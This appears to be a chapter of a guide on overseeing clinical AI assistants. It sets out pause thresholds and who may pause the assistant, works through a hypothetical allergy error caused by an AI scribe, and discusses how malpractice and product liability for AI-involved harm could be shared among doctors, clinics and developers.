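### When to pause the assistant and who may do it

Whoever monitors an assistant must be able to act on what they find. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for this: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A nurse who recognizes a dangerous suggestion but has to email the vendor to get the assistant switched off meets at most the first two conditions, knowledge and time.

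The thresholds below are examples for an assistant that suggests antibiotics and normally makes an error in 1 of 200 outputs. Each clinic should set its own thresholds before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the assistant running.

| Trigger | Action | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|
| One output that caused severe harm or could have | Pause that function at every site | Any clinician, at once; the clinical safety officer reviews the pause the same day |
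| Seven or more errors in a monthly sample of 600 | Pause new suggestions until someone has found the cause | The clinical safety officer |
| A penicillin suggested for an allergic patient in the weekly test cases | Return to the previous version, or pause | The clinical safety officer or the IT lead on duty |
| An error rate in one patient group at least twice the overall rate, in a sample of 600 from that group | Stop using the assistant for that group | The clinical safety officer |

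The medical director should decide when to restart the assistant, after a new test. People whose budget depends on the time the assistant saves should not hold the power to pause it. Grow Therapy gives its therapists a simple version of this power by letting each switch the coach off for one or all of their clients.

Clinicians in Kenya made fewer errors with AI Consult than without it, so a clinic that switched off a similar tool over a trivial fault could do more harm than good. The clinic should pause only the faulty function. It also needs a fallback that staff have practised, even if that only means typing their own notes.

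### An allergic reaction, from report to decision

Suppose the doctor in the fever-and-cough case did not notice that the scribe had written "no known drug allergies", and the false entry went into the patient's allergy list. Eight months later, the patient has another chest infection. A different doctor sees no allergies listed and accepts the assistant's suggestion of amoxicillin. After the first dose, the patient's face swells and she struggles to breathe. An ambulance crew treats her, she recovers, and her daughter phones the clinic.

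1. **The same day,** the clinic corrects the allergy list, alerts the pharmacy and tells the patient what it knows. The clinical safety officer stops the scribe from changing allergy lists. Staff save both drafts, the edit history, the software versions and any recording that still exists.
2. **Within three days,** staff compare the allergy lists with older letters. They find 11 other patients whose allergies have disappeared and phone them.
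3. **Within two weeks,** the vendor reproduces the fault. The daughter had said "I'm not allergic to anything" during the first visit, and the scribe attributed her words to the patient.
4. **The clinic then decides** that the scribe may go on drafting notes but may no longer write to the allergy list. Doctors must confirm allergies with the patient before they prescribe an antibiotic, and the clinic will test the scribe again in a month with two people speaking.

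No single person caused this injury. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often confuse: legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A court, a medical board, the clinic's management and a device regulator could each examine the same reaction and reach different conclusions.

| | What they owed the patient beforehand | What they owe her now |
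|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | The first should have checked the allergy line against the history, and the second should have asked about allergies. | An honest account and cooperation with the investigation |
| The clinic | Time for those checks, a scribe that could not overwrite an allergy, and regular sampling of notes | An explanation, a way to seek redress, and a search for other patients at risk |
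| The developer | Tests with several speakers and a warning about known failures | An investigation, a fix, and a warning to every other clinic that uses the scribe |

Agyei's framework also includes incident investigation, communication with patients and redress, but Agyei presents it as a proposal, not a list of existing legal duties. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) tells clinicians to learn how their AI tools work and notes that smaller organizations may have to set up their own governance.

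Doctors may not know what to do after such an error. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported limited legal and organizational support for responding to errors by decision-support software. Eight clinicians are too few to represent the profession, but a clinic can easily avoid this problem by naming one person for staff to call.

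### Malpractice and product liability

If the patient sues a doctor for malpractice, she generally has to prove that the doctor was less careful than a reasonable doctor would have been and that this injured her. Using AI does not change that test. The first doctor signed a false note, and the second prescribed a penicillin without asking about allergies, so both could be found liable. She could also sue the clinic, either as the doctors' employer or for its own failures.

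A product liability claim against the developer is harder in the United States. The patient would have to show that the scribe was defective or that its warnings were inadequate, and courts disagree about whether software is a product at all. The maker of a medical product can also often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

A contract can protect the developer further. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The case is a limited guide to language models because it depended on one contract in one state. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that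 companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If he is right, fewer developers will be able to rely on such a clause.

EU law is about to become more favourable to patients. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable even without negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it existed.

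### Whether "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility to doctors

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that the kind of oversight in the Alabama agreement shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. They describe a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the specialist accepts the AI's output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they must write a justification and reassure the patient. If the AI then proves right, the patient has been harmed and the specialist may be liable for the delay.

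They argue that the arrangement assumes doctors can care for patients while reliably catching the errors of complex systems whose workings they can't see. Doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention, so this assumption could easily fail. Yet the arrangement makes them the final guarantors of a product that someone else designed. The thyroid case also suggests that disagreeing with the AI takes more work and carries more legal risk than agreeing, so a cautious doctor will tend to agree.

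Others have reached similar conclusions. Price (2026) writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving physicians final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". *Who's really in the loop*, a paper in *The Lancet*, describes human-in-the-loop oversight as symbolic reassurance that puts responsibility on individuals and hides the role of institutions. Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors and dentists against claims, warns that treating human review as the ultimate safeguard overestimates human reliability. The trials with planted errors support this claim about reliability, since even trained doctors missed many of the errors.

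Toro-Tobon and colleagues overstate the guidance when they write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. Neither US device law nor the EU's AI Act requires approval of each output. This does not weaken their main point, because a contract or a clinic's own rules can make the doctor responsible whatever the regulator says.

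The best argument for holding doctors liable is that they often know things nobody else does. A doctor can hear the crackles in a patient's chest or ask her what happened when she took penicillin. A developer can't do that for each patient, and doctors who faced no liability would have less reason to do it. There is also the moral argument that a patient is owed someone who answers for the decision. In Australia, a dermatologist who runs an AI company has gone further and proposed exempting software from device regulation if a clinician supervises it under defined criteria. The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare* presents his case that the exemption would formalize safety and allow enforceable standards for tools that doctors already use.

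This reply is convincing only for errors that the doctor had a realistic chance of catching. If the allergy is on the screen and the doctor still prescribes amoxicillin, it is fair to hold the doctor responsible. The second doctor could have asked one more question, but no doctor can recheck every line of a record that colleagues and software have written over years. The proposed Australian exemption has the same weakness as the US one unless its criteria include a measured catch rate.

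### Proposals for sharing liability

The American Medical Association wants the law to divide responsibility among physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the association's issue brief from the autumn of 2026 gives each group distinct duties. The association argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal claims. A clinic that signs one may end up paying for the developer's mistake.

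In November the association called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants developers to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

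The association represents doctors, who would benefit most from its policy. The policy also depends heavily on the phrase "as intended". If a scribe's instructions require the doctor to verify every line, the developer can argue that any doctor who missed an error did not use it as intended. The first doctor in the allergy case would then get no protection, although the second might. Protecting doctors from liability could also leave the patient with nobody to sue if the developer has protected itself by contract. Compulsory insurance for developers is therefore essential to the plan.

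Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring requires both the vendor, which can compare errors across hundreds of clinics, and the clinic, which alone can check a note against its own patient's history.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's more modest short-term proposal, in which regulators and hospitals would give clinicians clear, limited roles in overseeing AI, along with training and continuing monitoring. A court could also decide much more easily who failed the patient if the clinic had written down that the doctor must confirm drug allergies and that the vendor must test whether the assistant mixes up speakers.

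A fair rule would put most of the liability on whoever could have prevented the error most easily. A clinic's planted-error tests could provide some of the evidence. If reviewers catch nearly every penicillin prescription for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, a doctor who misses one has probably been careless. If reviewers miss three quarters of the cases in which the chatbot failed to ask a necessary question, the fault for such an omission lies mainly with the chatbot's design and with the clinic that relied on review to catch it.

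A clinic can negotiate its own contract without waiting for new laws. It should refuse to indemnify the vendor for defects in the vendor's product, and ask for proof of insurance, prompt notice of serious errors at other clinics, and the right to pause the product without a penalty. It should also ask its malpractice insurer in writing whether the doctors' policies cover harm that involves AI, because any gap in coverage has to be fixed before a patient is harmed.
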